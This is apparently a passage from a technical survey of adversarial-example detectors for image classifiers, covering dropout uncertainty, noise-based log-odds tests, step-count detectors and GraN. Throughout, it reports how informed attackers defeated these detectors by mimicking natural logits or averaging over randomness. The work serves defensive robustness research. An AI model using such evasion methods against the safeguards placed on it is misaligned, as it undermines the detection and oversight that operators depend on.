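Smith and Gal next tried a harder task, distinguishing cats from dogs in photographs. They took a large network trained on other photographs, retrained its last layers with dropout, and ran it 20 times per picture. The attacks were the fast gradient method, BIM and the momentum iterative method (MIM), a stronger variant of BIM in which each step keeps part of the direction of earlier steps. The legitimate pictures included noisy ones. At the smaller of two budgets, mutual information had an AUROC of 0.728 against BIM, 0.657 against MIM and 0.557 against the fast gradient method. Predictive entropy had AUROCs of 0.071, 0.048 and 0.426 against the same attacks.

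Entropy could also be useful here, although Smith and Gal conclude that only mutual information is. Its AUROC of 0.071 against BIM means that attacked pictures nearly always had lower entropy than legitimate ones, so a detector that flagged unusually low entropy would have had an AUROC of 0.929, well above the 0.728 for mutual information. Such a detector would miss borderline errors, though, and an informed attacker could evade it by stopping at an ordinary level of confidence.

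Malinin and Gales (2018), in *Prior Networks for Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, found that mutual information could also fail. They tested a dropout network on CIFAR-10 against attackers who did not know about the detector, and counted an attack as successful only if it changed the predicted class and escaped detection. They set the threshold where this joint success rate equalled the false positive rate. The detector caught FGSM attacks, but BIM and MIM had joint success rates above 90% even at small budgets, so at that threshold the detector was also flagging more than 90% of natural images. Its AUROC against these two attacks was below 0.5, and it did no better than the entropy of a single run without dropout.

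Malinin and Gales suggest flagging any picture whose uncertainty is far above or below a typical value, though they note that a detector with two settings is harder to evaluate. Smith and Gal got better results with mutual information, but it is hard to say why, because the two experiments used different pictures, different networks and dropout in different layers.

Tuna, Catak and Eskil (2021), in *Closeness and Uncertainty Aware Adversarial Examples Detection in Adversarial Machine Learning*, tracked the network's uncertainty on a single image as the budget of a BIM attack grew. Uncertainty peaked at about the point where the predicted class changed, then fell as the network became confident in the wrong class. Across MNIST, the AUROC of the variance score against BIM dropped from 0.93 to 0.60 when the budget rose from 0.12 to 0.30 of the full brightness range. Against C&W it stayed at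 0.97 or 0.98, as expected of an attack that usually stops near the boundary. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC against BIM rose from 0.82 to 0.89 when the budget doubled from 0.02 to 0.04, so a larger budget doesn't always make an attack harder to detect.

A network using dropout can also be confident about pictures that no attacker has touched. Smith and Gal used an autoencoder with only two code values so they could map the pictures it could produce and colour the map by the network's uncertainty. The map had what they call "holes", regions far from any training picture where the network was still confident. In one hole, the network classified a meaningless shape as a 2 with high confidence.

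Li and Gal (2017), in *Dropout Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks with Alpha-divergences*, explain why this can happen. The usual training objective penalises the dropout approximation for including weights that the true posterior rules out, but not for leaving out weights that the posterior allows. The approximation therefore tends to cover one group of good solutions and miss the others. The random versions of the network are then too similar, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

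### What happened when the attacker knew about the detector

Carlini and Wagner tested the dropout score against all three kinds of attacker. They used 30 runs per picture, though the exact number made little difference above 20. On MNIST, a threshold of 0.02 caught 96% of FGSM and JSMA pictures and wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of natural ones. When an unaware attacker used the stronger C&W attack, the detector caught 75% on MNIST and, to their surprise, 95% on CIFAR-10. They give no separate false positive rates for these, so the 95% is hard to compare with other detectors' results.

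The fully informed attacker knew everything except which units the detector would drop. Carlini and Wagner's first attack of this kind failed, and the detector still caught 60% of the pictures. They traced the failure to how they had written the attack's objective, which made the search for a suitable picture work badly. With a different objective, the attack fooled the defence 98% of the time. The first attempt alone would have made the detector look much stronger than it was.

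The assumption that wrong answers are unstable failed because some pictures close to the original lead nearly every random version of the network to the same wrong class. A detector that measures disagreement misses these pictures. The assumption did hold for the unaware attacker's pictures, which only had to fool one fixed network.

Dropout does provide some protection, in that these pictures are further from the original. On MNIST, the average $L_2$ change rose from 2.05 to 3.68, slightly less than the 3.81 needed to evade the density estimate. This is equivalent to shifting all 784 pixels by about 34 of the 255 grey levels, and Carlini and Wagner say that the changes were becoming visible. On CIFAR-10, the required change grew about fivefold, to 1.1, which is equivalent to shifting all 3,072 colour values by about 5/255. Those changes remained imperceptible, so dropout gave less practical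 protection on CIFAR-10 despite the larger relative increase.

A partly informed attacker, who had to build the attack on a substitute network, still succeeded on 90% of MNIST images. Increasing the distortion by 15%, to an average of 4.23, raised the success rate to 98%.

Carlini and Wagner count this result in the detector's favour, and call dropout the only one of the ten detectors that was "not completely broken". Even a fully informed attacker can't predict which units will drop, so they have to find an image that works on many versions of the network. This is nearly as hard as attacking a network whose weights are unknown. On CIFAR-10, attacks that transfer between networks need about four times as much distortion as those that don't, and Carlini and Wagner believe this explains most of the fivefold increase.

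Malinin and Gales also attacked the uncertainty scores directly. They could evade the dropout detector when they had full access to the network, but attacks built on one network failed altogether on another. This seems to conflict with the 90% that Carlini and Wagner reported. One likely reason is that Carlini and Wagner designed their attack to work across many random versions of a network, which also helps it transfer. They also let the distortion grow as far as necessary, whereas Malinin and Gales set a fixed limit.

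### Would more varied versions help?

Smith and Gal don't find dropout a convincing defence on its own, and they attribute its weakness to a crude approximation of the posterior. If they are right, versions of the network that differ more from one another should leave fewer holes. They trained several dropout networks from different random starting weights and pooled their runs. Even a small group removed some of the holes from their map.

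A deep ensemble usually omits dropout and instead measures how much several complete, independently trained networks disagree. However, independent training doesn't guarantee that the networks make different mistakes. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), a study of networks that stand in for engineering simulations, warns that an ensemble shows little uncertainty when its members' solutions are highly correlated, even if their shared prediction is inaccurate. That study involves no attackers, but an attacker could exploit the same weakness, because adversarial inputs that fool one network often fool others trained separately.

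Better approximations of the posterior have not solved the problem either. In *Attacking Bayes*, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) tested several kinds of Bayesian network, including some trained with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow sampling method often treated as the standard for accuracy. One of their three tasks was to detect adversarial inputs from the network's uncertainty. Even relatively unsophisticated attacks succeeded against all the networks. This is strong evidence that dropout's failure isn't due only to its crude approximation of the posterior, although even Hamiltonian Monte Carlo doesn't reproduce the posterior of a large network exactly.

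Feng and colleagues also found conceptual and experimental errors in earlier papers that had claimed Bayesian networks were inherently robust. *Adversarial Examples Detection with Bayesian Neural Network* (2021) is more favourable to these networks. It describes a detector that compares the distributions of values in several hidden layers, and it reports strong results against high-confidence and customised attacks. Given the history of such claims, independent attacks on the detector would be more convincing than its designers' own tests.

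Researchers still propose dropout uncertainty as a warning signal in particular applications. In *Uncertainty Quantification In Surface Landmines and UXO Classification Using MC Dropout* (2025), a landmine classifier had an uncertainty of 0.222 on one clean image, and FGSM attacks raised it to 0.278 at the smallest budget and 0.555 at the largest. But uncertainty was also fairly high on some clean images, and a handful of examples can't establish a false positive rate. *Probabilistic Segmentation for Robust Field of View Estimation* (2025) found higher uncertainty when laser scanner data contained false points. Those points were spread uniformly at random, which is a much easier test than points placed by someone trying to keep the uncertainty low.

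*Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025) targeted the uncertainty itself. A Bayesian network was good at filtering out unfamiliar images by keeping only the images with the lowest predictive entropy, but small changes to the images shifted the entropy enough to make this filter unreliable. Lowering the entropy of unfamiliar images was harder than raising the entropy of others. This somewhat favours the defender, because an attacker has to lower the entropy to get past a detector.

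## What does adding random noise to the input reveal?

Unlike dropout, adding noise to the picture works with any classifier whose logits the defender can read, because the randomness is outside the network. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, built a detector that classifies many noisy copies of a picture and measures how the logits shift. On CIFAR-10, against an attacker unaware of the detector, it flagged 99.1% of attacked pictures and 0.2% of natural ones. A year later, Tramèr and colleagues cut the detector's detection rate to 0% without increasing the perturbation budget.

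Roth and colleagues argue that simply trusting the label given to noisy copies of an input rarely defeats an attack, because the amount of noise needed to restore the right label usually reduces accuracy too much. In their experiments, noise raised the probability of the original class faster than that of any other class, but never enough to make it the highest. Their detector therefore measures this rise rather than requiring the label to change.

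### The log-odds test

Let $f_y(x)$ be the logit of the predicted class $y$ and $f_z(x)$ the logit of a rival class $z$. The log-odds are the difference between them:

$$f_{y,z}(x) = f_z(x) - f_y(x)$$

This equals the logarithm of the ratio between the two classes' probabilities. It is always negative, because the predicted class has the highest logit, and it rises towards zero as the rival catches up. The test has four steps:

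1. Add random noise $\eta$ to the picture and compute the shift $g_{y,z}(x,\eta) = f_{y,z}(x+\eta) - f_{y,z}(x)$ for every rival class.
2. Subtract the mean shift $\mu_{y,z}$ for that pair of classes and divide by its standard deviation $\sigma_{y,z}$. The defender estimates both in advance from natural training pictures.
3. Average the result over many draws of noise to get a score $\bar{g}_{y,z}(x)$.
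4. Flag the picture if the score for any rival exceeds the threshold $\tau_{y,z}$ for that pair.

The second step is necessary because some classes are easier to confuse than others. For example, noise might routinely make a truck look slightly more like an automobile, but the same shift from truck towards frog could be suspicious.

The table gives logits for two made-up examples. The first is a natural picture of a truck, whose logits of 9 for truck, 4 for automobile and 1 for frog become 8.2, 4.5 and 1.1 on average under noise. The second is a picture of a truck that an attacker has altered so that the network calls it a frog. Its logits of 12 for frog, 3 for truck and 2 for automobile become 8, 5.5 and 2.2 on average under noise.

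| Picture | Predicted class and rival | Log-odds | Log-odds under noise | Shift | Usual shift (mean, standard deviation) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural truck | truck, automobile | −5 | −3.7 | 1.3 | 1.0, 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Natural truck | truck, frog | −8 | −7.1 | 0.9 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Attacked truck | frog, truck | −9 | −2.5 | 6.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 12 |
| Attacked truck | frog, automobile | −10 | −5.8 | 4.2 | 0.6, 0.6 | 6 |

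If every threshold were 3, the test would accept the natural truck and flag the attacked one. The noisy copies of the attacked truck still have a higher logit for frog than for truck, so noise alone would not have corrected the label.

The scores can correct the predicted label. The simplest rule is to choose the rival class whose score exceeds its threshold by the most, which is truck in the example. Roth and colleagues got better results with a small logistic regression for each predicted class, which takes the scores for all the rivals and outputs a corrected label. They trained these regressions on PGD attacks.

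### Why noise partly undoes an attack

Roth and colleagues suggest that standard attacks fit the details of one picture too closely, so random noise partly spoils them. They plotted the network's average prediction around attacked pictures and found that the wrong answers lay in a narrow cone, with the original class more probable on either side. Noise therefore tends to push the picture out of the cone and back towards its original class.

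An attacked picture is also far closer to its original than to any other picture in the dataset. At a budget of 8/255, the $L_2$ distance to the original averaged 7.5% of the distance to the next nearest picture. This helps explain why the shift under noise favours the original class over a third class.

Attacked pictures were slightly farther from the nearest class boundary than natural pictures, with an average $L_2$ distance of 0.37 compared with 0.27. This doesn't support the idea that the test simply picks out pictures close to a boundary.

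### Results against the two kinds of attacker

Roth and colleagues tested the detector on three CIFAR-10 networks with a PGD budget of 8/255. The largest, a WideResNet, was 96.2% accurate on natural pictures but only 2.6% accurate on attacked ones. Correcting the labels raised its accuracy on attacked pictures to 92.7%. They also tested five networks on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with a budget of 2/255. Detection rates on ImageNet ranged from 99.6% to 99.9%, with false positive rates between 0.3% and 1.9%.

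The detector also caught most attacks of kinds not used to train the label correction. On a medium-sized CIFAR-10 network, it caught 96.1% of $L_2$ PGD attacks at a false positive rate of 1.0%, and 91.6% of C&W attacks at 4.8%. Roth and colleagues chose the detection test's thresholds using attacked pictures as well as natural ones, although they call the test "completely attack agnostic".

Roth and colleagues then tested a fully informed attacker, who used PGD but averaged the loss over 100 noisy copies of the input at each step, much as Carlini and Wagner had averaged over random versions of the network to defeat dropout. Attacking the test statistic directly worked less well.

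| CIFAR-10 network | Detection rate, unaware attacker | False positive rate | Detection rate, fully informed attacker | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet | 99.1% | 0.2% | 71.4% | 4.5% |
| 7-layer network | 95.0% | 0.8% | 75.5% | 2.8% |
| 4-layer network | 93.8% | 1.4% | 81.3% | 4.1% |

The drop is larger than it looks, because the two tests used different thresholds. Roth and colleagues aimed for a false positive rate below 1% against the unaware attacker but allowed up to 5% against the informed one. A stricter threshold would have caught fewer of the informed attacker's pictures. They claim in their introduction that even an attacker aware of the defence "cannot evade our detector", although more than a quarter of the attacks on the WideResNet evaded it.

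They also compared the 71.4% with the 2% detection rate implied by Carlini and Wagner's 98% success against dropout. This comparison favours the log-odds test because its attacker had to stay within 8/255, while Carlini and Wagner's attack could change the picture as much as it needed.

### Sensitivity to noise and excess confidence

Tramèr and colleagues found no obvious errors in this evaluation, apart from how few results it reported beyond the detection rates. To see why the informed attacks had failed, they split the average shift into two parts. Leaving out the standardisation, it is

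$$\mathbb{E}_\eta\left[g_{y,z}(x,\eta)\right] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\eta\left[f_z(x+\eta) - f_y(x+\eta)\right]}_{s_1} + \underbrace{f_y(x) - f_z(x)}_{s_2}$$

The first part, $s_1$, measures sensitivity to noise and is large and positive if noise often changes the prediction to the rival class. The second, $s_2$, measures confidence, which is the predicted class's lead over the rival before noise is added. Either part can make a picture's score suspicious.

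Standard attacks produce one anomaly or the other. C&W's borderline errors have a large $s_1$ because noise easily changes their label, while PGD's confident errors have an unusually large $s_2$. The table shows this with made-up logits for attacks that cause a truck to be classified as a frog. The usual shift (mean 0.5, standard deviation 0.5) and the threshold of 3 are the same as before.

| Attack | Logits (frog, truck) | Under noise | $s_1$ | $s_2$ | Shift | Score |
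|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C&W | 5.1, 5.0 | 3.5, 6.0 | 2.5 | 0.1 | 2.6 | 4.2 |
| PGD | 12, 3 | 8, 5.5 | −2.5 | 9 | 6.5 | 12 |
| PGD averaged over noise | 20, 2 | 15, 3 | −12 | 18 | 6 | 11 |
| Imitation of a natural frog | 9, 4 | 8.3, 4.3 | −4 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

The third row corresponds to the informed attacker in Roth and colleagues' test. Averaging over noise makes the wrong answer steadier and so lowers $s_1$, but the attack doesn't limit the model's confidence. The same approach had worked against dropout because the dropout score depends only on how much the random runs differ. The log-odds test also compares the noisy copies with the picture before noise is added, so a picture that the model classifies very confidently can fail the test even if every noisy copy gets the same label.

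An attacked picture can evade the test only if the model's prediction is about as steady under noise as it is for a natural picture, and no more confident. Tramèr and colleagues searched for such pictures using the detector's published code, the WideResNet and the original budget of 8/255, again assuming a fully informed attacker.

They first searched for attacked pictures whose logits matched those of a natural picture from another class, without considering noise. The network misclassified every one. The detector caught 17% of them when it used one kind of noise and 10% when it combined ten kinds, although the combined version had to classify thousands of noisy copies of each picture. When they also required the match to hold under noise, the detection rate fell to 0%, below the false positive rate, so the detector flagged attacked pictures less often than natural ones.

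This attack averaged over noise with expectation over transformation, the same standard technique that Roth and colleagues had used, but it averaged a different quantity. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that averaging over a detector's randomness is not enough if the attack optimises the wrong objective. Roth and colleagues had also found that detection barely changed between 10 and 1,000 PGD steps, but this offered little reassurance because extra steps towards high confidence, which is the wrong objective, only preserve the anomaly that the test detects.

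Noise partly undid the attacks used in testing, but that doesn't mean every misclassified picture within the budget has the same weakness. Networks trained on attacked pictures are harder to push into imitating another class's logits, so this particular attack would probably fail if the detector protected such a network. Tramèr and colleagues don't say how well the combination would resist an attack designed for it.

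### An independent attack on the same test

Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, reached the same conclusion separately. They call their method a mimicry attack, because it produces pictures whose logits, with and without noise, resemble the averages for natural pictures of the target class. Their attacker had full knowledge of the defence and a budget of 8/255. They used a different CIFAR-10 network, and every version of the attack fooled the classifier more than 99% of the time. With one medium level of noise, the log-odds test gave these results:

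| Attacker | Detection rate at 1% false positives | Detection rate at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Unaware of the detector | 96.6% | 99.9% |
| Averages the loss over noise | 3.6% | 48.8% |
| Mimics natural logits | 0.3% | 2.2% |

The second row shows how much an evaluation can depend on the chosen false positive rate. At 5%, the detector seems to stop about half of the noise-averaging attacks, but at 1% it stops almost none. At higher noise levels, it caught between 58% and 78% of these attacks even at a 1% false positive rate. The mimicry attack worked at all four noise levels Hosseini and colleagues tried, with a detection rate of at most 2.2%.

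To test whether a more flexible detector could use the same information better, they also trained a small neural network on the logits of each picture and the average logits of its noisy copies. It caught at least 97.8% of the unaware attacker's pictures at a 1% false positive rate, even with noise so weak that the original test caught only 38.2%. Against mimicry, it caught at most 1.6% at a 5% false positive rate.

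Retraining the detector helped only until the attacker adapted to it. A detector trained on mimicry attacks caught 62.7% of them, but the rate fell to 1.7% when the attacker targeted the new detector. Hosseini and colleagues then repeated this cycle of attack and retraining for 25 rounds. The final detector caught 83.1% of the original mimicry attacks but only 2.9% of new attacks aimed at it. All of these detection rates were measured at a 5% false positive rate.

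They conclude that no statistic of the logits can reliably distinguish attacked pictures from natural ones, but their experiments used only one network and one small detector design, which isn't enough to prove this. A plausible reason they give for the failure is that a classifier can label pictures correctly without responding to noise in any particular way, so an attacker can imitate the normal response and still get the wrong label. The attackers in both re-evaluations could read the network's weights, whereas *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) considers an attacker who can only send queries to the log-odds detector.

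### Attacked pictures that are unusually steady

More recent experiments suggest that noise may not expose even standard attacks unless it is strong enough. Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, studied CLIP, a model that matches pictures with written descriptions. CLIP turns each picture into a list of numbers called an embedding and compares it with the embeddings of possible descriptions. Xing and colleagues added random noise to pictures and measured how far the embedding moved as a fraction of its original length:

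$$\frac{\|f(x+\eta) - f(x)\|}{\|f(x)\|}$$

When the noise changed each colour value by at most 1/255 or 4/255, the embeddings of PGD-attacked pictures moved less than those of natural pictures. Xing and colleagues call this "false stability" and treat a small movement as the warning sign. A detector that flagged large movements would tend to flag natural pictures at these noise levels. The embeddings of attacked pictures moved disproportionately far only under stronger noise.

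Their results don't directly contradict those of Roth and colleagues, who measured log-odds in ordinary classifiers and combined several strengths of noise. The original log-odds test also did much worse with weak noise in Hosseini and colleagues' experiments. It caught 38.2% of the unaware attacker's pictures when the noise had a standard deviation of slightly more than 1/255, and 96.6% when the noise was ten times stronger. This may be because PGD moves a picture well past the boundary, so small disturbances all lead to the same wrong answer. In any case, a defender can't assume that attacked pictures are always less stable than clean ones, even if the attacker doesn't know about the detector.

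### Adding a count of gradient steps

An attacker can defeat a noise test by pushing the image far enough into the wrong class that noise doesn't change its label. Yu, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*, tried to detect this by combining a noise test with a test of how easily a further attack would change the label.

The noise criterion is the sum of absolute differences between the class probabilities before and after adding Gaussian noise to the input, $\Delta = \|h(x) - h(x+\eta)\|_1$. Feature squeezing uses the same distance, but with simplified copies of the input instead of noisy ones. A large $\Delta$ suggests that the input is adversarial. Yu and colleagues found that a fully informed attacker could easily bypass this criterion when it was used alone.

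For the second criterion, the detector attacks the incoming picture and counts how many gradient steps it takes to change the label. It makes one count for reaching a chosen class and another for reaching any other class. A large count is suspicious because natural pictures are normally easy to attack. If an attacker pushes a picture far enough into the wrong class that noise no longer changes its label, the picture also becomes unusually hard to attack again. The detector flags a picture if $\Delta$ or either count exceeds its threshold.

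Natural pictures can pass both tests because random noise rarely moves them far towards the nearest boundary. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Suppose the nearest boundary is flat and an $L_2$ distance of 1 away, which an attacker could cover by changing every value by less than 1/255. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 per value moves the picture a total distance of about 39, but typically moves it only about 0.1 towards or away from the boundary. To change the label, the noise in that direction would have to be ten standard deviations from its average, so a picture can be very close to a boundary and still keep its label under noise.

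Yu and colleagues argue that an attacked picture can't easily have both properties. When they attacked the noise criterion alone on ImageNet, $\Delta$ fell into the natural range after about 100 attack steps. At about the same point, the number of steps needed to reach another class began to rise above the natural range. The trade-off also appeared in attacks on the whole detector. The table shows detection rates for one PGD-style attack with three step sizes, all at a false positive rate of 20%.

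| Step size of the attack | Noise criterion alone | Steps to a chosen class alone | Combined detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 58.5% | 20.5% | 49.4% |
| 0.03 | 13.2% | 64.9% | 49.0% |
| 0.1 | 6.6% | 72.4% | 61.2% |

The noise criterion worked relatively well against the attack with small steps. With large steps, the attack evaded the noise criterion, but the step count worked well against it. The combined detector sometimes did worse than the better criterion alone because its criteria shared one false-positive allowance. But its worst result, 49.0%, was much better than the worst result of either criterion alone.

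### What the combined detector achieved

The combined detector caught 97.6% of PGD attacks and 98.1% of C&W attacks on ImageNet, at a false positive rate of 5%, when the attacker was unaware of the detector and had a budget of 0.03 (just under 8/255). At a budget of 0.1, where the changes to the image are often visible, it caught 89.6% of PGD attacks and 57.0% of C&W attacks.

Yu and colleagues gave the fully informed attacker the larger budget and tested six versions of the attack. The lowest detection rate on ImageNet was 49.0% at a false positive rate of 20%, and 26.4% at 10%. The same kind of attack cut feature squeezing's detection rate to almost zero. On CIFAR-10, the combined detector's lowest detection rates were 37.4% and 18.7% at the same two false positive rates.

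These figures were better than those of earlier detectors, but the detector would still be hard to use, because an operator would have to reject one natural picture in five to stop about half of the attacks. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the false positive rate is relatively high, and they don't claim that informed attackers can't defeat the detector. It is also slow. Checking a natural picture takes about five seconds, almost all of it spent counting gradient steps.

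The reasoning behind the detector also fits CIFAR-10 less well. Its pictures have far fewer pixel values, so natural ones tend to be further from a boundary, and the CIFAR-10 network could tolerate only a tenth as much noise as the ImageNet one. Yu and colleagues therefore recommend the detector only when natural pictures are close to a boundary and steady under noise.

### The combined detector against a better attack

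Tramèr and colleagues doubted that the original informed attack had tested the detector properly. The attack combined four goals into a single sum, with an adjustable weight on only one of them. They suspected that the goal of fooling the classifier had dominated the sum, so the attack was barely optimised to evade the detector.

Tramèr and colleagues also found a problem in how the detector counted steps. Standard $L_\infty$ PGD uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so every step moves the picture by about the same amount and the number of steps roughly indicates the distance to a decision boundary. The detector's version kept the gradient's size, which can be below 0.00001 when the network is confident and as large as 1 when it is undecided. A picture that the network classified confidently could therefore need many steps even if it was close to a boundary. This means the count partly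 measured gradient size, which other detectors use directly as a score. Yu and colleagues told them the sign was left out on purpose. Tramèr and colleagues think the detector would probably have worked better with the standard version, but they didn't test this.

Their own attacker was fully informed and stayed within the limits Yu and colleagues had set on changes to the pictures. The attack reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, and the detector flagged none of the attacked pictures on either dataset.

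The attack succeeded because pushing a picture into the wrong class changes its steadiness under noise and its distance from a boundary at different rates. Between the original and a confidently misclassified version, there is often a picture that is already steady under noise but still close enough to a boundary to pass the step count. The trade-off that Yu and colleagues measured was real, but some pictures could still pass both tests. The two properties can occur together, as they do in natural pictures, so the detector relied on no misclassified picture within the budget having both.

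Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences in the same work, including the log-odds test and the combined detector. Nearly all thirteen had originally been published with an attack designed to evade them. Before publishing, Tramèr and colleagues contacted the designers of every defence, and twelve groups replied and confirmed that the new results were accurate.

### Checking whether an attack is strong enough

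A detector that catches most informed attacks may be robust, or the attacks may be poor. The original papers on these two detectors gave readers no simple way to tell which. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, propose a check that doesn't require a better attack. They alter the classifier's last layer so that a successful adversarial input must exist within the budget for each test picture, and then run the original attack. If the attack can't find that input, its failure against the real defence is not evidence of robustness.

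Detectors need two versions of this check. In the first, the attack has to find one of the planted inputs, which the detector accepts. An attack that ignores the detector could still pass, because a detector built for the original task may rarely reject anything in the altered one. The second version therefore requires the attack to find an input that the detector flags. An attack that passes both versions must be taking the detector into account.

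Zimmermann and colleagues applied the check to the evaluations of thirteen published defences, some with detectors and some without. Eleven failed, while the stronger attacks that had broken those defences passed. Passing is only a minimum requirement, since the planted inputs may be easier to find than those that would defeat the real defence.

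## What does the size of the gradient reveal?

A noise test usually has to run the network many times on each picture. A detector based on gradient size can need much less computation, because a gradient takes roughly one forward and one backward pass. Lust and Condurache's detector, GraN, works this way and scores well against standard attacks. But the size of the gradient depends largely on how confident the network is in its prediction, and an attacker can raise that confidence.

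### How GraN computes its score

Lust and Condurache start from the idea that misclassified inputs have larger gradients than correctly classified ones. GraN processes a picture $x$ in six steps:

1. Run the network on $x$ and record the predicted class $y$.
2. Blur $x$ slightly to get a smoothed copy $\tilde{x}$.
3. Run the network on $\tilde{x}$ and compute the loss of its output against $y$, the class predicted for the original picture.
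4. Compute the gradient of that loss with respect to the network's weights.
5. For each layer, add up the absolute values of that layer's gradient entries. This is the $L_1$ norm, and it reduces all of a layer's entries to one number.
6. Feed these numbers into a logistic regression, which outputs the probability that the network has misclassified $x$.

The blur is very mild. It averages neighbouring pixels using bell-shaped weights with a standard deviation of 0.4 pixels. Each pixel keeps about 85% of its own value and takes nearly all the rest from its four closest neighbours. A person would hardly notice it, but a fine pattern that alternates from one pixel to the next loses about 30% of its strength.

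### Why the norm mostly measures confidence

The norm is easiest to interpret at the last layer. Suppose this layer multiplies a list of features $h$ by weights $W$ to produce the logits, with no added constants, and the loss is cross-entropy. If $p_i$ is the probability of class $i$, the gradient of the loss with respect to that class's logit is $p_i - 1$ for the predicted class and $p_i$ for every other class. The gradient with respect to the weight that connects feature $j$ to class $i$ is the logit's gradient times $h_j$.

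To get the $L_1$ norm, we add up the absolute values over all classes and features. Writing $p$ for the probability of the predicted class, that class contributes $1 - p$. The other classes contribute the sum of their probabilities, which is also $1 - p$. The norm is therefore

$$\|\nabla_W L\|_1 = 2(1-p)\,\|h\|_1$$

where $\|h\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute feature values. In GraN, both $p$ and $h$ come from the smoothed picture, although $y$ comes from the original.

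Without smoothing, a prediction with a probability of 0.99 gives a norm of $0.02\,\|h\|_1$, whether the prediction is right or wrong. If smoothing removes enough of an attack to lower that probability to 0.30, the norm rises to $1.40\,\|h\|_1$, 70 times as large if the features stay the same size. The table illustrates this with made-up probabilities for a natural picture of a truck and three attacked versions that the network classifies as a frog, and gives the norms as multiples of $\|h\|_1$.

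| Picture | $p$ without smoothing | Norm | $p$ with smoothing | Norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural truck | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.97 | 0.06 |
| Borderline attack | 0.52 | 0.96 | 0.10 | 1.80 |
| Confident attack that smoothing weakens | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.30 | 1.40 |
| Confident attack that survives smoothing | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.04 |

A borderline error has a large gradient norm even without smoothing. A confident error has a small norm, as a confident correct answer does, unless smoothing disturbs the prediction. The last row shows an attack that would avoid detection.

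The gradients in earlier layers follow the same pattern to some extent. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes the gradient, starts from the differences $p_i - 1$ and $p_i$ and multiplies them by the network's weights and local slopes as it works back through the layers. If these differences are close to zero, the gradient is usually small in every layer. The earlier layers can still add information, because their gradients also depend on which rival class has the remaining probability and how sensitive the network is at that input.

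The last-layer norm is also closely related to feature squeezing, which compares the class probabilities for a picture and a simplified copy. If the network is completely certain of the original prediction, the sum of absolute differences between its probabilities for the original and the smoothed copy is $2(1-p)$. In that case, GraN's last-layer norm is a feature-squeezing score multiplied by the size of the features. This similarity calls for caution because Yu and colleagues' informed attack cut feature squeezing's detection rate to almost zero.

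### GraN against standard attacks

Lust and Condurache compared GraN with LID, a detector based on local intrinsic dimensionality. At each layer, LID measures how far a picture's internal values are from those of its nearest neighbours among 100 random training pictures. The table gives both detectors' AUROC when trained and tested on the same attack.

| Dataset | Detector | FGSM | BIM-A | BIM-B | JSMA | C&W |
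|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | GraN | 0.995 | 0.985 | 0.992 | 0.958 | 0.920 |
| MNIST | LID | 1.000 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.999 |
| CIFAR-10 | GraN | 0.988 | 0.847 | 0.997 | 0.994 | 0.999 |
| CIFAR-10 | LID | 0.992 | 0.822 | 1.000 | 0.988 | 0.992 |
| SVHN | GraN | 1.000 | 0.919 | 1.000 | 0.991 | 0.999 |
| SVHN | LID | 1.000 | 0.873 | 1.000 | 0.978 | 0.973 |

GraN did better than LID against BIM-A, JSMA and C&W on both colour datasets, but LID did better against every attack on MNIST. GraN's lowest score on MNIST was 0.920, against C&W. Lust and Condurache suggest that a network trained on simple digits relies on only a few features, so an attack can change all of them, leaving little evidence against the wrong answer and a small gradient. They argue that in a more varied dataset, other features still contradict the wrong answer. They don't test this explanation separately.

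BIM-A on CIFAR-10 was hard for both detectors, and the last-layer formula doesn't explain why. BIM-A stops as soon as the model misclassifies the image, so its images should have large gradients even without smoothing. C&W usually stops close to the decision boundary too, yet GraN's AUROC was 0.999 against C&W and only 0.847 against BIM-A.

GraN scores highly against BIM-B, possibly because smoothing weakens the attack's confident errors enough to produce a large gradient, or because the logistic regression trained on BIM-B learned to flag small gradients. An AUROC alone can't distinguish between the two.

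### How much smoothing helps

Lust and Condurache (2021), in *Efficient detection of adversarial, out-of-distribution and other misclassified samples*, tested GraN on two larger networks with and without smoothing. Smoothing helped most against C&W and DeepFool, and less against FGSM and BIM. They attribute this to C&W and DeepFool making smaller changes to the image, which a mild blur can remove, whereas removing larger changes would take a stronger blur that also destroys useful detail.

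From the formula alone, we might expect the opposite, because borderline errors already have large gradients without smoothing, while confident errors need smoothing to produce them. Separate training for each attack could again explain the difference. Without smoothing, a regression trained on confident errors could still detect them by their small gradients, so it would perform almost as well.

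Lust and Condurache also tried replacing the blur with a small gradient step, which other detectors use to prepare a picture, but it took longer and didn't improve detection. Replacing the logistic regression with a neural network of two or three layers didn't help either, so the layer norms probably contain little extra information that a more flexible detector could use.

They also divided the list of layer norms into ten parts and trained GraN on one part at a time. No part was consistently the most useful. In some tests almost any part did as well as the whole list, while in others every part did much worse. If the last few layers are enough for an application, the detector can stop the backward pass early to save time.

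### What GraN costs

On CIFAR-10, GraN adds only 35 parameters to the classifier, one for each gradient norm and one constant. LID needs 307,266, because it stores 100 colour pictures of 3,072 values each and has 66 parameters in its logistic regression. GraN ran in 0.5% of the time LID took. LID could be faster if it stored the internal values for its 100 pictures instead of recomputing them, but Lust and Condurache say that it would then need even more storage and that GraN would still take less than half as long.

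GraN's speed advantage depends on the network. In tests on larger networks, GraN added 0.01 seconds to each classification on a 30-layer network. On a 100-layer network it added 0.04 seconds, while LID took only 0.02. The backward pass takes up most of GraN's time, and it takes longer in deeper networks.

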